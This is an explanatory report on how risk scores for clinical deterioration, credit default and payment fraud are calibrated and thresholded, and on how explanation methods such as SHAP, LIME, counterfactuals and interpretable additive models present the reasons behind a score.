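# Explaining AI risk scores to clinicians, lenders and fraud analysts, and whether explanation leads to justified trust

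## What a risk score is and how it becomes a risk level

A risk score is a number that a statistical model assigns to a case to express how likely a bad outcome is, such as a patient's deterioration, a borrower's default or a fraudulent payment. Professionals often see the score in a less precise form called a risk level, which is a category such as low, medium or high. Software assigns the level by comparing the score with fixed cutoffs called thresholds. Many systems also display an explanation, which is information intended to show why the model gave the case that score.

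Hospitals, banks and payment firms still leave many decisions based on risk scores to people. They hope an explanation will help those people follow the score when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Whether it does depends partly on what the score and the label "high" mean, and these meanings differ a good deal between systems.

### Three screens

On a hospital ward, the screen shows a deterioration score, such as eCARTv5, which predicts whether a patient will die or move to intensive care within the next 24 hours (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*). The score updates with every new entry in the patient's electronic record. Doctors and nurses decide how to respond to a high score, and they usually have hours to do so, though sometimes much less. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson,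 Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six such scores on 362,926 hospital stays. The median time between the first high-risk alert and the deterioration was 11 hours for eCARTv5 and one hour for the Epic Deterioration Index, the most widely available score of this kind. (Both studies have authors at AgileMD, the company behind eCARTv5.) A missed deterioration can leave staff falsely reassured about a patient who needs help. False alarms take nurses and intensive-care beds away from other patients, and staff who see too many of them stop responding.

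*Managers Versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) examines 37,449 ratings of business borrowers at a large American bank. A scorecard, a formula that awards points for the borrower's characteristics, estimates the likelihood of default, and the bank converts the total into a rating from 1 (safest) to 15. A loan manager then reads the borrower's wider file, including factors that are harder to measure, such as the quality of the firm's leadership. The manager may then move the rating up or down, which bankers call notching. Managers at this bank notched mostly towards higher risk, and mostly for borrowers in the middle of the scale. The bank uses the final rating to help decide whether to lend. It can lose much of the principal if it lends to a firm that defaults, but turning away a sound firm loses it the interest and leaves the firm without a loan.

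The fraud analyst has the least time to decide. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an online retailer where software approves payments with low scores, declines those with high scores and sends the rest to analysts. An analyst sees the addresses, the goods, the device and the card's history, then approves the payment, declines it or passes it to a senior colleague. Reviews took under a minute on average when analysts could see the score. If an analyst approves a fraudulent payment, the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge to the card processor and may attract more fraud. Declining an honest payment may lose the retailer the sale and possibly the customer.

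### From inputs to a level

eCARTv5 shows the whole route from data to level. It takes 97 inputs: vital signs, laboratory values, age, nurses' records such as the amount of oxygen delivered, and recent trends in these. The model is a gradient-boosted machine, an algorithm that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors left by the trees before it. Churpek and colleagues fitted it to 901,491 admissions. Its output is a probability, which the software rescales to a score from 0 to 100. A score of 93 or more counts as moderate risk and a score of 97 or more as high risk.

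Because the rescaled score runs from 0 to 100, a doctor who has not learned the scale could easily misread it as a percentage. In a group of 162,335 stays that the software scored in real time, the average score was 53, but patients deteriorated in only about 3.5% of stays in the study as a whole. A patient with a score of 53 is therefore close to an average ward patient, whose chance of needing intensive care is far below 50%.

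### Discrimination and calibration

A good risk score should rank cases correctly, and its probabilities should match how often the outcome occurs. A model can do either one without the other.

Discrimination is a score's ability to rank cases above non-cases. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of cases caught against the share of non-cases wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In 1.77 million past admissions, eCARTv5 had an AUC of 0.834, compared with 0.766 for the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a points system simple enough to work out by hand.

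A risk score is calibrated if, at every value, the predicted risk closely matches how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 20% of the cases given a 20% risk go on to have the outcome.

The AUC depends only on rank order, so it does not measure whether the probabilities are the right size. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but a woman almost certain to have cancer would appear to have a risk below 1%, and a surgeon who relied on that number would choose the less extensive operation. A calibrated model can also fail to rank patients. If 5% of patients on a ward deteriorate and a model gives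 every patient a risk of 5%, the model is calibrated because the predicted risk matches the observed rate. But its AUC is 0.5, and a doctor cannot use it to decide whom to visit first.

A model can rank patients well and still overestimate their risk. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two British models of ten-year heart risk that other researchers had tested on two million patients. NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 and QRISK2-2011 had 0.771, so Framingham ranked patients slightly better, but it overestimated their risk. At the usual threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham 206. Framingham would have labelled nearly 100 more men per 1,000 "high risk" because of its poor calibration, which AUC does not measure.

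Calibration often fails when a model is used somewhere new. University hospitals treat sicker patients than regional ones, so a model built at a university hospital tends to overstate risk at a regional one. Calibration can also worsen over the years as referral patterns and treatments change. Overfitting, in which a model too complex for its data fits noise, makes high risks too high and low risks too low. The training procedure can distort the probabilities as well. Churpek and colleagues fitted eCARTv5 to a sample thinned out so that half of the cases had the outcome, a common remedy when the outcome is rare. Raw probabilities from such a sample are far too high for an ordinary ward until someone corrects them. When the researchers checked the finished score on new patients, predicted and observed rates agreed closely at low scores, but the model underestimated the risk at high scores,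 where alerts occur.

Developers test calibration less often than they should. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of models for heart surgery, reports that appraisals of machine-learning prediction models across medicine have repeatedly found that calibration is the performance measure most often left out.

### Points on a credit scale

Credit scores run in the opposite direction from ward scores: more points mean less risk. Lenders build the scale on odds, the number of borrowers who repay for each one who does not. If 50 repay for every one who defaults, the odds are 50 to 1 and the chance of default is 1 in 51, or about 2%. The conversion is

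score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The lender makes two choices: which score should correspond to which odds, and how many points should double the odds. The second choice fixes the factor:

factor = (points that double the odds) / ln 2

The documentation of toad, a software library for building scorecards, gives a textbook example in which 600 points stand for odds of 50 to 1 and every 20 points double the odds. The factor is 20 / ln 2 = 28.85. Substituting 600 points and odds of 50 to 1 into the first equation gives an offset of 600 − 28.85 × ln 50, or about 487. Because ln 1 is zero, a borrower with that score is as likely to default as to repay.

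| Score | Odds of repaying | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 1.6 to 1 | 39% |
| 560 | 12.5 to 1 | 7.4% |
| 580 | 25 to 1 | 3.8% |
| 600 | 50 to 1 | 2.0% |
| 620 | 100 to 1 | 1.0% |

Each drop of the same number of points multiplies the odds of default by the same factor, but it can add very different amounts of risk. Going from 620 to 600 adds one percentage point to the chance of default, while going from 580 to 560 adds more than three and a half percentage points.

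The formula doesn't determine what risk a given number of points represents. SAS's *Create a Scorecard with a Logistic Regression Model*, a software tutorial, sets 600 points at odds of 30 to 1 instead, which makes the chance of default at 600 about 3.2%. Sinay, Jiang and Jennings (2025), in *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores*, matched their scale to an existing credit bureau score on which 650 points meant odds of 4.7 to 1, or a bad-loan rate of 17.5%. On the textbook scale, 650 points would mean a rate of roughly 0.35%, about one-fiftieth as high. Some of the difference comes from how each lender defines a bad loan, which the score doesn't show. Sinay and colleagues counted any loan that was 60 days overdue within 18 months or written off at any time.

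The conversion can also spoil a model's calibration, as the same paper shows. Sinay and colleagues sorted about 20,000 loans into 20 groups by a machine-learning model's raw output, which ran from 0 to 1. They counted the good and bad loans in each group and fitted a line from output to log odds, which is the usual method. A score of 650 was meant to correspond to odds of 4.7 good loans to 1 bad, but the observed odds were 6.6 to 1. A lender would have expected about one bad loan in six and found about one in eight. When they fitted a curve with a cubic term instead, the observed odds at 650 were closer to the target, at 4.3 to 1. Both versions ranked the borrowers in the same order, apart from rounding, so their AUCs would have been nearly the same. The results come from a single private data set.

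### Why most "high" alerts are false alarms

A probability alone does not settle a decision. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the example of a predicted cancer risk of 40%, which is no use to a doctor who does not know whether 40% is high or low. The threshold defines what counts as high. Sensitivity and specificity then describe how the alarm performs at that threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the alarm flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag.

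The base rate is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs. If 1,000 patients have a base rate of 5%, 50 will deteriorate and 950 will not. An alarm with a sensitivity of 80% sounds for 40 of the 50 and misses 10. With a specificity of 90%, it stays silent for 855 of the 950 and sounds falsely for 95. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, are correct. The rest are false even though the alarm is performing as described, because patients who will not deteriorate far outnumber those who will.

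The same alarm looks very different where the outcome is rarer or more common.

| Base rate | True alarms per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |

Hospital data look much like the upper rows. In the stays that Edelson and colleagues examined, 4.6% of patients deteriorated. At the high-risk threshold, the share of readings followed by deterioration within 24 hours ranged from 14.5% for the Epic index to 23.3% for eCARTv5. At the moderate threshold, it ranged from 6.3% to 17.3%. Counting whole stays instead of single readings raises the share slightly. Of the 46,682 patients who triggered a high eCARTv5 alert at some point, 12,711 (27%) deteriorated. In the larger group of hospitals that Churpek and colleagues studied, only 14.2% of readings that met the same cut-off of 97 were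 followed by deterioration, though the two studies sampled readings differently.

The alerts are still useful. The rates published by Edelson and colleagues imply that about 1.1% of readings came within a day before a deterioration. A patient with a high eCARTv5 reading was about twenty times more likely to deteriorate within a day than a patient with a reading picked at random. "High" is a fair description of that relative risk, but a doctor who takes it to mean "probable" will overestimate the patient's chance of deteriorating.

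### Where to put the threshold

The people who set a threshold are deciding how to weigh two kinds of error. Suppose the true probability of the outcome is p. Acting is a mistake if the outcome was never coming, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Failing to act is a mistake if it was coming, so the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C(miss). Acting is cheaper when p exceeds

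C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same rule from the benefit of treating a sick person and the loss from treating a healthy one. It adds that clinicians and patients will weigh these differently, so there is no single correct threshold for a disease.

The rule also works in reverse, so we can infer from a threshold how someone weighs the two kinds of error. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains that a man who would accept a prostate biopsy at a cancer risk of 20%, but not below it, regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For ADNEX, surgeons often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each one that a patient needed. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues report that clinicians in different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable.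 At 5%, a missed cancer counts 19 times as much as a needless operation, and at 40% it counts one and a half times as much. Two women with the same tumour and the same calibrated score could therefore receive different labels in two hospitals without either hospital making a statistical error.

A false alarm can be the worse mistake. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the rule to donor kidneys, where the choice is whether to keep a kidney in the standard order of offers or take it out. In the paper's main results, wrongly keeping a kidney in sequence counts as twice as bad as wrongly removing it, which puts the threshold at two-thirds.

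The same calculation can be done for fraud with the retailer's figures. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that a wrongly declined customer abandons the purchase half the time and has a 10% chance of taking away future business worth three times the purchase. Wrongly declining a $100 payment therefore has an expected loss of $50 plus $30, or $80. They set the cost of an approved fraud at three times the payment, or $300. The rule then gives 80 / 380, so the retailer should decline a payment once the chance of fraud passes about 21%. Nearly four in five of the customers declined right at this threshold are honest.

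When the threshold is below 50%, as in the biopsy, ADNEX and fraud examples, a case can be labelled "high" even though it will probably turn out fine. The threshold is the minimum for the label, while the 30% in the worked example is an average over everyone who triggered the alarm. Some of those patients were well above 30% and others only just above the threshold, and the label "high" doesn't distinguish between them.

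The rule works only if p is a calibrated probability. If the probabilities are inflated, as with the Framingham model, a 20% threshold flags people whose real risk is below 20%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a hospital with a calibrated score also knows how to move its threshold when the base rate or the consequences of an error change. If the score only ranks patients, the hospital has to find the new threshold by trial.

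### The review band

A payment firm can also pay a person to review a case before deciding whether to act. The firm does this for scores in a middle range, called the review band, and decides the rest automatically. At the retailer above, the band ran from 500 to 617 on a scale of 1,000.

*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives such a band from costs. Suppose a review always costs the same and always reaches the right answer. Automatic approval has an expected cost of p × C(miss), which is tiny when p is close to zero. Automatic refusal has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), which is tiny when p is close to one. Review is worthwhile wherever it costs less than either automatic decision.

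For the $100 payment, suppose a review costs $10 (an invented figure). The firm should automatically approve the payment if the fraud probability is below 3.3%, because a 3.3% chance of losing $300 is an expected loss of $10. It should automatically decline the payment above 87.5%, where the remaining 12.5% chance of losing $80 also comes to $10. Anything in between goes to an analyst. If a review costs $40, the band for analysts shrinks to between 13% and 50%. At about $63 the band disappears, because that is the highest expected loss from an automatic decision, reached at the 21% line.

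This is a sensible account of why firms have people review cases with mid-range scores, but it makes the large assumption that reviewers are never wrong. Reviewers get the cases on which the model is least informative, often with little time, and each mistake they make reduces the value of review below what the formula assumes. If an explanation could make reviewers more accurate without taking much more time, it would have economic value that a firm could measure.

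### Trust, reliance and the claim for explanations

Much of the argument about explanations depends on the meaning of "trust", a word people use for at least two things. In this report, trust is a person's belief that the system will perform well, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the system's advice. Researchers measure it from behaviour, for example by recording whether an analyst declines a payment after seeing a high score. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

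People can report more confidence without acting differently. In the experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, analysts who saw only the score and the payment data said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time. With one type of explanation added, the figure rose to 36%. More confident analysts would be expected to pass fewer cases to senior colleagues, but the number they passed did not fall significantly. The explanation would have seemed to work if the researchers had used only a questionnaire. However, there were only three analysts, and confidence in one's own decision is not quite the same as trust in a model.

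A hospital or bank should want calibrated trust, which is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not, rather than simply more trust. "Calibrated" here describes a person's trust, though the term is also used for scores. eCARTv5 had an AUC of 0.909 for obstetric patients and 0.810 for patients with heart failure, so a doctor with calibrated trust would rely on its ranking more for obstetric patients. A doctor who trusted it equally for both would trust it too much or too little in at least one group, even if the score performed well on average.

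It is harder to define what makes a single score wrong. If a patient with a 30% risk stays well, that doesn't make the score wrong, since seven in ten such patients should stay well. No explanation can identify those seven in advance. An explanation could help when the user has information that the model lacks. The most important input to eCARTv5 is the patient's highest breathing rate in the past 24 hours. If a nurse types 32 instead of 22, the value is plausible enough to go unnoticed and can keep the score too high for a day. A colleague can't spot the error from "high risk" alone. If the alert adds "mainly because of breathing rate", the colleague might check the patient, find normal breathing and discount the alert. But the same explanation could also do harm by making a mistaken score seem medically sound.

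Amarasinghe and colleagues state the optimistic expectation as a testable hypothesis that explanations direct analysts to the relevant data, help them confirm or override the model's prediction, and so improve their decisions. More generally, the claim is that people who can see the reasons for a score become better at telling which scores to follow and which to reject.

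## How the reasons for a score are computed

Software can compute the reasons for a score by several methods, and different methods can give different reasons for the same person. An invented loan applicant is the example for each method here. She uses 90% of her credit card limit, has applied for credit four times in the past year, has a three-year credit history and has never paid late. The lender estimates her chance of default at 34% and declines anyone above 25%, so it turns her down, and the loan officer wants to see why.

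### Scorecards

A scorecard's reasons are the points the applicant gets for each characteristic. The lender divides each characteristic into categories, such as card use above 80%, and assigns points to each category. The software looks up the applicant's categories and adds the points. On the textbook scale described earlier, a 34% chance of default corresponds to 506 points, and the pass mark, a 25% chance, corresponds to 519.

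The points come from the records of past borrowers. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe the conventional method, which starts with a category's weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = ln(share of defaulters in the category / share of other borrowers in the category)

If 30% of defaulters but 10% of other borrowers used more than 80% of their card limits, the weight of evidence for that category is ln 3, or 1.10. A logistic regression then fits a coefficient for each characteristic to account for its overlap with the others. With a coefficient of 0.8 and the textbook factor of 28.85, heavy card use would lower the score by 1.10 × 0.8 × 28.85, or about 25 points, compared with a category equally common in both groups.

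When lenders refuse an application, they give short standard statements called reason codes. A lender chooses these by comparing the applicant with a reference applicant and ranking the characteristics by how many points the applicant lost on each.

| Characteristic | Her points | Reference applicant | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card use (90%) | 100 | 126 | 135 |
| Applications in past year (four) | 116 | 134 | 134 |
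| Credit history (three years) | 110 | 110 | 150 |
| Late payments (none) | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Total | 506 | 550 | 599 |

The reference applicant uses 30% of the card limit, has no recent applications and otherwise has the same record as the actual applicant. Compared with this reference, she loses 26 points on card use and 18 on applications, so the leading reason code is high card use. Compared with the best possible categories, she loses 40 points on her short credit history and 35 on card use, so the leading reason becomes her credit history, although her record and score have not changed.

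Nair, Feng and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo report in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) that lenders commonly choose a reference close to the best values. The researchers thought a middle value, such as the median, was more reasonable. US credit rules accept more than one kind of comparison.

Clinical points systems need no reference applicant because zero usually means normal. A nurse who adds up a patient's National Early Warning Score and gets 7 already knows the reasons for it, which might be 3 points for fast breathing, 2 for needing oxygen and 2 for a rapid pulse.

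Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a model this simple gives card use of 85% the same weight of evidence in a clean fifteen-year file as in a two-year file with recent missed payments. Many machine-learning models can treat the two files differently, but that makes it harder to say how much of the score is due to card use.

### Dividing a score between inputs that interact

Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with a machine-learning model that also puts the applicant's risk at 34%. A is her card use and B is her recent applications. For now, the software replaces any input it treats as unknown with the reference applicant's value. Her other details match the reference applicant's, so they make no difference.

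| What the model knows | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 10% |
| A only | 20% |
| B only | 16% |
| Both | 34% |

Card use alone adds 10 percentage points and applications alone add 6, but together they add 24. The extra 8 points appear only when both are present, so it isn't obvious which input should get them.

One solution is to reveal the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and average the points each input adds. If the software reveals card use first, card use adds 10 points and applications then add 14. If it reveals applications first, they add 6 and card use then adds 18. Card use therefore gets 14 points, the average of 10 and 18, and applications get 10, the average of 14 and 6. The two shares add up to the 24-point rise.

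These averages are Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. For any number of inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is input i's share, and F is the set of all inputs. The sum Σ runs over every set S of inputs that doesn't contain i, including the empty set. |S| and |F| are the numbers of inputs in S and F. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! equals 1. v(S) is the model's output when given only the inputs in S, and S ∪ {i} is S with i added. The second bracket is the change in output from adding i. The first is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, which is always one half when there are two inputs.

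A simpler method replaces one input at a time with its reference value and records how far the prediction falls. In the loan example, replacing card use lowers the risk by 18 points, from 34% to 16%, and replacing applications lowers it by 14, from 34% to 20%. These add up to 32 points, more than the 24 to be explained, because the method counts the 8 shared points twice.

The double counting can be much larger. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, used this one-at-a-time method on QCancer, a tool that estimates cancer risk from symptoms and other risk factors. The algorithm gave a fictitious 65-year-old woman a 31.9% risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer. Removing her difficulty swallowing would lower the risk by 30.8 points, and changing her age to 40 would lower it by 28.7. Each figure correctly answers a "what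 if" question, but the six effects shown add up to about 108 points, so a doctor shouldn't read them as shares of the 31.9% risk.

### SHAP and TreeSHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted Shapley values to prediction models under the name SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations). The method starts from the base value, which is the model's average prediction before any inputs for the case are known. Each input's share is the change in the average prediction when that input becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. If the base value is 10% in the loan example, the explanation is 10% plus 14 percentage points for card use and 10 for applications.

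Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that give each input one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three properties: the numbers sum to the prediction, a missing input gets zero, and an input's number does not fall if the model changes so that the input's contribution rises or stays the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this solution is unique only after someone has chosen v, the rule for what the model outputs when some inputs are unknown.

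The professional usually sees a bar chart. The loan experiment in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) used purple bars for contributions towards rejection and green bars for contributions towards acceptance, with longer bars for larger contributions. The units can be hard to interpret because many models add up log odds (the logarithm of the odds) and convert to a probability only at the end, so their SHAP values are often in log odds too. On that scale, the applicant's card use contributes 0.90 and her applications 0.63, which mean little to most loan officers.

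Explanations for clinicians can use even less familiar units. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) used a related method, Integrated Gradients, to explain a neural network that predicts deterioration on the ward. The method gradually moves every input from a baseline to the patient's value and adds up each input's effect on the prediction along the way. For one patient, the contribution of oxygen supply at 25.8 hours after admission was 4.5 standard deviations above the average.

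Computing exact Shapley values for an arbitrary model takes a lot of computation because the number of input combinations doubles with each extra input. Twenty inputs have about a million combinations, and the 97 inputs of eCARTv5, the deterioration score described earlier, have more than 10²⁹. General-purpose software therefore samples some of the combinations, so its estimates can vary from run to run.

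*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes a faster way to compute exact attributions for models built from decision trees, known as TreeSHAP. Where a tree tests an unknown input, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that went each way. It tracks all the combinations of inputs as it moves down the tree, instead of running separately for each. Because a boosted model adds up the outputs of its trees, the algorithm can add up their attributions too. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that stable answers from sampling would take almost two days of processor time for their kidney-disease data, which covered 10,745 visits and 333 inputs. TreeSHAP was several orders of magnitude faster on models of moderate size, with no sampling variation.

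### The choice of reference population

Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software has to fill the gap. Suppose it has the applicant's number of applications, which is four, but not her card use. It could average the model's output over the card use of borrowers who also made four applications. If those borrowers tend to use their cards heavily, the software will attribute some of the effect of card use to applications. It could instead average over the card use of all borrowers. This keeps the effects of the two inputs separate but can feed the model combinations that no real borrower has. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid the worst of these combinations by treating card limit, balance and percentage used as a single block, since any two of them determine the third.

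The software could also compare the applicant with particular people, as lenders do for reason codes. Suppose it chooses approved applicants who also use 90% of their limits but have made no recent applications. The model estimates their risk at 20%. The software then attributes the whole 14-point difference to her four applications and none of it to her card use.

In simulated credit records, Sudjianto and Burakov found that the choice of comparison group changed the leading reason for a decline far more often than errors in the model did. They ran the simulation five times and took 400 declined applicants from each run. They compared each one first with 50 randomly chosen applicants who had only just passed, and then with the 50 from the same range whom the model treated most similarly. The leading reason changed for 32% of the declined applicants. When they kept the comparison group fixed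 and replaced the fitted model with the formula that had generated the data, it changed for only about 7%.

Overlapping inputs can also obscure a reason by splitting it up. Nair and colleagues applied baseline Shapley, which uses a single reference applicant, to a simulated card applicant with an 86% chance of default. Three separate measures of late payment received 31%, 29% and 17% of the gap in log odds, and length of credit history received 27%. When the researchers treated the late-payment measures as one input, its share was 76%, well ahead of credit history at 30%. (The shares can exceed 100% because another input counted in the applicant's favour.)

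### LIME

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It can be used on any model that can be run, without access to the model's inner workings. LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, varying her card use, her applications and other inputs, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to her actual data, and presents the simple model's coefficients as the explanation.

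In the notation of Lundberg and Lee, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model and π is the weight each copy receives for its closeness to the case. L measures how far g's outputs are from f's, using those weights, and Ω is a penalty that keeps g simple, for instance by limiting the number of inputs.

For the loan applicant, suppose the predicted risk changes in a straight line whenever one input changes and the other stays fixed. If the copies are all very close to her record, the fitted line adds 0.3 points of risk for each percentage point of card use and 3.5 for each application. She differs from the reference applicant by 60 percentage points of card use and four applications, so the two contributions are 18 and 14 points. If the copies are instead spread evenly over the whole range between the reference applicant and her, the contributions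 are 14 and 10, the same as the Shapley values. The officer would see a similar bar chart in both cases, and it would not show how wide a neighbourhood the software had used.

Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME for setting its weights by rule of thumb. They derived the weights that make the regression produce Shapley values, and the resulting method, Kernel SHAP, works on any model. Nair and colleagues objected that a straight line that fits well around a declined applicant may fit badly around an approved one, because the two applicants may be very different.

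### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have led to a different decision, rather than dividing the score into parts. The software searches for the smallest change to the record that would move its score across the threshold. For the loan applicant, the change must bring the predicted risk to 25% or less.

She would pass if her card use were 60% instead of 90%. She would also pass with one recent application instead of four, which would put her risk at 23.5%. Which change is smaller depends on how the software measures distance. Card use has to move half of the way to the reference value and applications three-quarters of the way, so the change in card use is smaller on that measure. If the software counts only how many inputs change, the two are equal.

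The search also needs constraints, or it may recommend something impossible. The applicant can pay down her card, but she can't withdraw an application she made last spring and can only wait until it is more than a year old. The software should not recommend a younger age, and if it lowers her card use, it must also change the balance or the limit. Nair and colleagues discuss restricting the search to inputs that an applicant can change more easily. They also point out that lenders estimate the boundary between approval and refusal from data, so an applicant who makes exactly the recommended change may be relying on an uncertain estimate.

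Some programs offer several options. Cau and Spano used DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) to show three altered versions of an application beside the original, with the changed values highlighted. For this applicant, a third option could be card use of 65% and three applications, which gives a risk of about 24%.

On a hospital ward, a counterfactual is more useful as a comparison than as advice. Brown and colleagues used a method that replaces as few of a patient's measurements as possible with other patients' values to bring the predicted risk below the 95th percentile. For one patient, it replaced the heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen supply. Turning down the oxygen would lower that patient's score, but a doctor would not turn it down for that reason.

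### Rules and similar cases

A rule-based explanation gives conditions that are enough to produce the model's decision. The Anchors method tests conditions on altered copies of the case and looks for a set under which the decision almost always stays the same. One rule for the loan applicant would be "if card use is at least 80% and there are three or more recent applications, decline." The model gives a score of 27.8% or higher to any applicant who meets these conditions and otherwise matches her.

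The rule usually comes with two numbers, precision and coverage. Precision is the proportion of cases meeting the conditions for which the model gives the same decision, and coverage is the proportion of all cases that meet them. Cau and Spano required a precision of 95% and then looked for the rule with the widest coverage. Adding conditions tends to make a rule more precise but reduces its coverage. In the ward study, one rule had four conditions: lactate above 1.4, any supplemental oxygen, a breathing rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92, each at a specific hour.

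The officer could instead look at similar past cases. Cau and Spano's software scaled the inputs so that large money amounts would not dominate, then found the three closest applications in the training data and showed the model's predictions for them. The borrowers' repayment records would give an officer a better check on the score, because the model may have made the same mistake on those three applications as on the current one. Similar cases show how the model computed a score only if it predicts from them, as nearest-neighbour models do.

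*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) matches explanation methods to the questions a person judging a loan might ask. The table extends that idea to the invented applicant.

| The officer's question | Method | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the risk 34%? | SHAP | Base 10%, card use +14, applications +10 |
| What would a slight change do? | LIME, close copies | 0.3 points of risk per point of card use, 3.5 per application |
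| What is the least she would have to change? | Counterfactual | Card use of 60%, all else the same |
| What was enough for a refusal? | Anchors | Card use of 80% or more with at least three applications |
| How does the model treat people like her? | Similar cases | Three earlier files, all declined |

All five answers are correct for the same model and applicant. An officer who sees only one of them may have the answer to a different question from the one she had in mind. Real explanations can also describe the model incorrectly.

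### Models simple enough to read

A lender can avoid much of this by using a model people can read directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) summarises the concern: explanations added afterwards may not match how the model actually works, so a model that is interpretable by design is often preferable for high-stakes decisions based on tables of data. Even Lundberg and Lee start from the idea that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

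Modern readable models go well beyond the scorecard. A generalised additive model draws a curve for each input, reads off the value for the case and adds up the results. The explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research, also allows selected pairs of inputs to have a joint effect. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) gives the general form, which for a risk score is

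log odds = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where β₀ is a constant, xᵢ is the value of input i, fᵢ is the curve for that input and fᵢⱼ is the joint effect of inputs i and j. The training procedure takes the inputs in turn, fits a shallow tree to the remaining error using one input at a time, and repeats the cycle many times. It also averages models fitted to different random samples of the data. An analyst can inspect each curve as a line chart and each joint effect as a heat map before the lender scores anyone.

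The loan example fits this form if we work in percentage points for simplicity. The prediction starts at 10, then adds 10 for card use, 6 for applications and 8 for having both. The officer can see the 8 points as a separate item, but if the lender needs a ranked list of single reasons, it still has to divide them. For models of this kind, Nair and colleagues split each joint effect by the same averaging as before, which again gives 14 for card use and 10 for applications. A readable model shows the calculation, but the lender still has to choose a reference applicant.

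A model can also be too simple to give sensible reasons. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues simulated deaths that depended only on age and body mass index, then fitted a linear model to them. As they made the true relationship more curved, the linear model put more weight on inputs that did not affect the outcome. A doctor who read its coefficients correctly could still learn something false about the patients. Additive models with flexible curves reduce this risk, though they can still miss interactions among three or more inputs.

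Researchers disagree about whether readable models are less accurate. According to *Improving Explanations* (2026), some hold that simpler models predict less well, while others hold that this loss is seldom seen in practice. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that explainable boosting machines are as accurate as random forests and XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when there is little of it. Boosted trees are a harder comparison than neural networks because they generally predict better on tabular data, as the same paper notes.

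*Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) tuned and compared several readable models. The paper's own additive neural network performed best, and about as well as a similar model without the readable structure. Explainable boosting machines also did well. Nair and colleagues used their simulated card data to test a milder restriction, which prevented a neural network from lowering an applicant's predicted risk because of, for example, more missed payments. The restricted network had an AUC of 0.797 on new cases, compared with 0.787 for the unrestricted one. The restriction matched the researchers' beliefs about the data they were imitating, so it had a good chance of helping.

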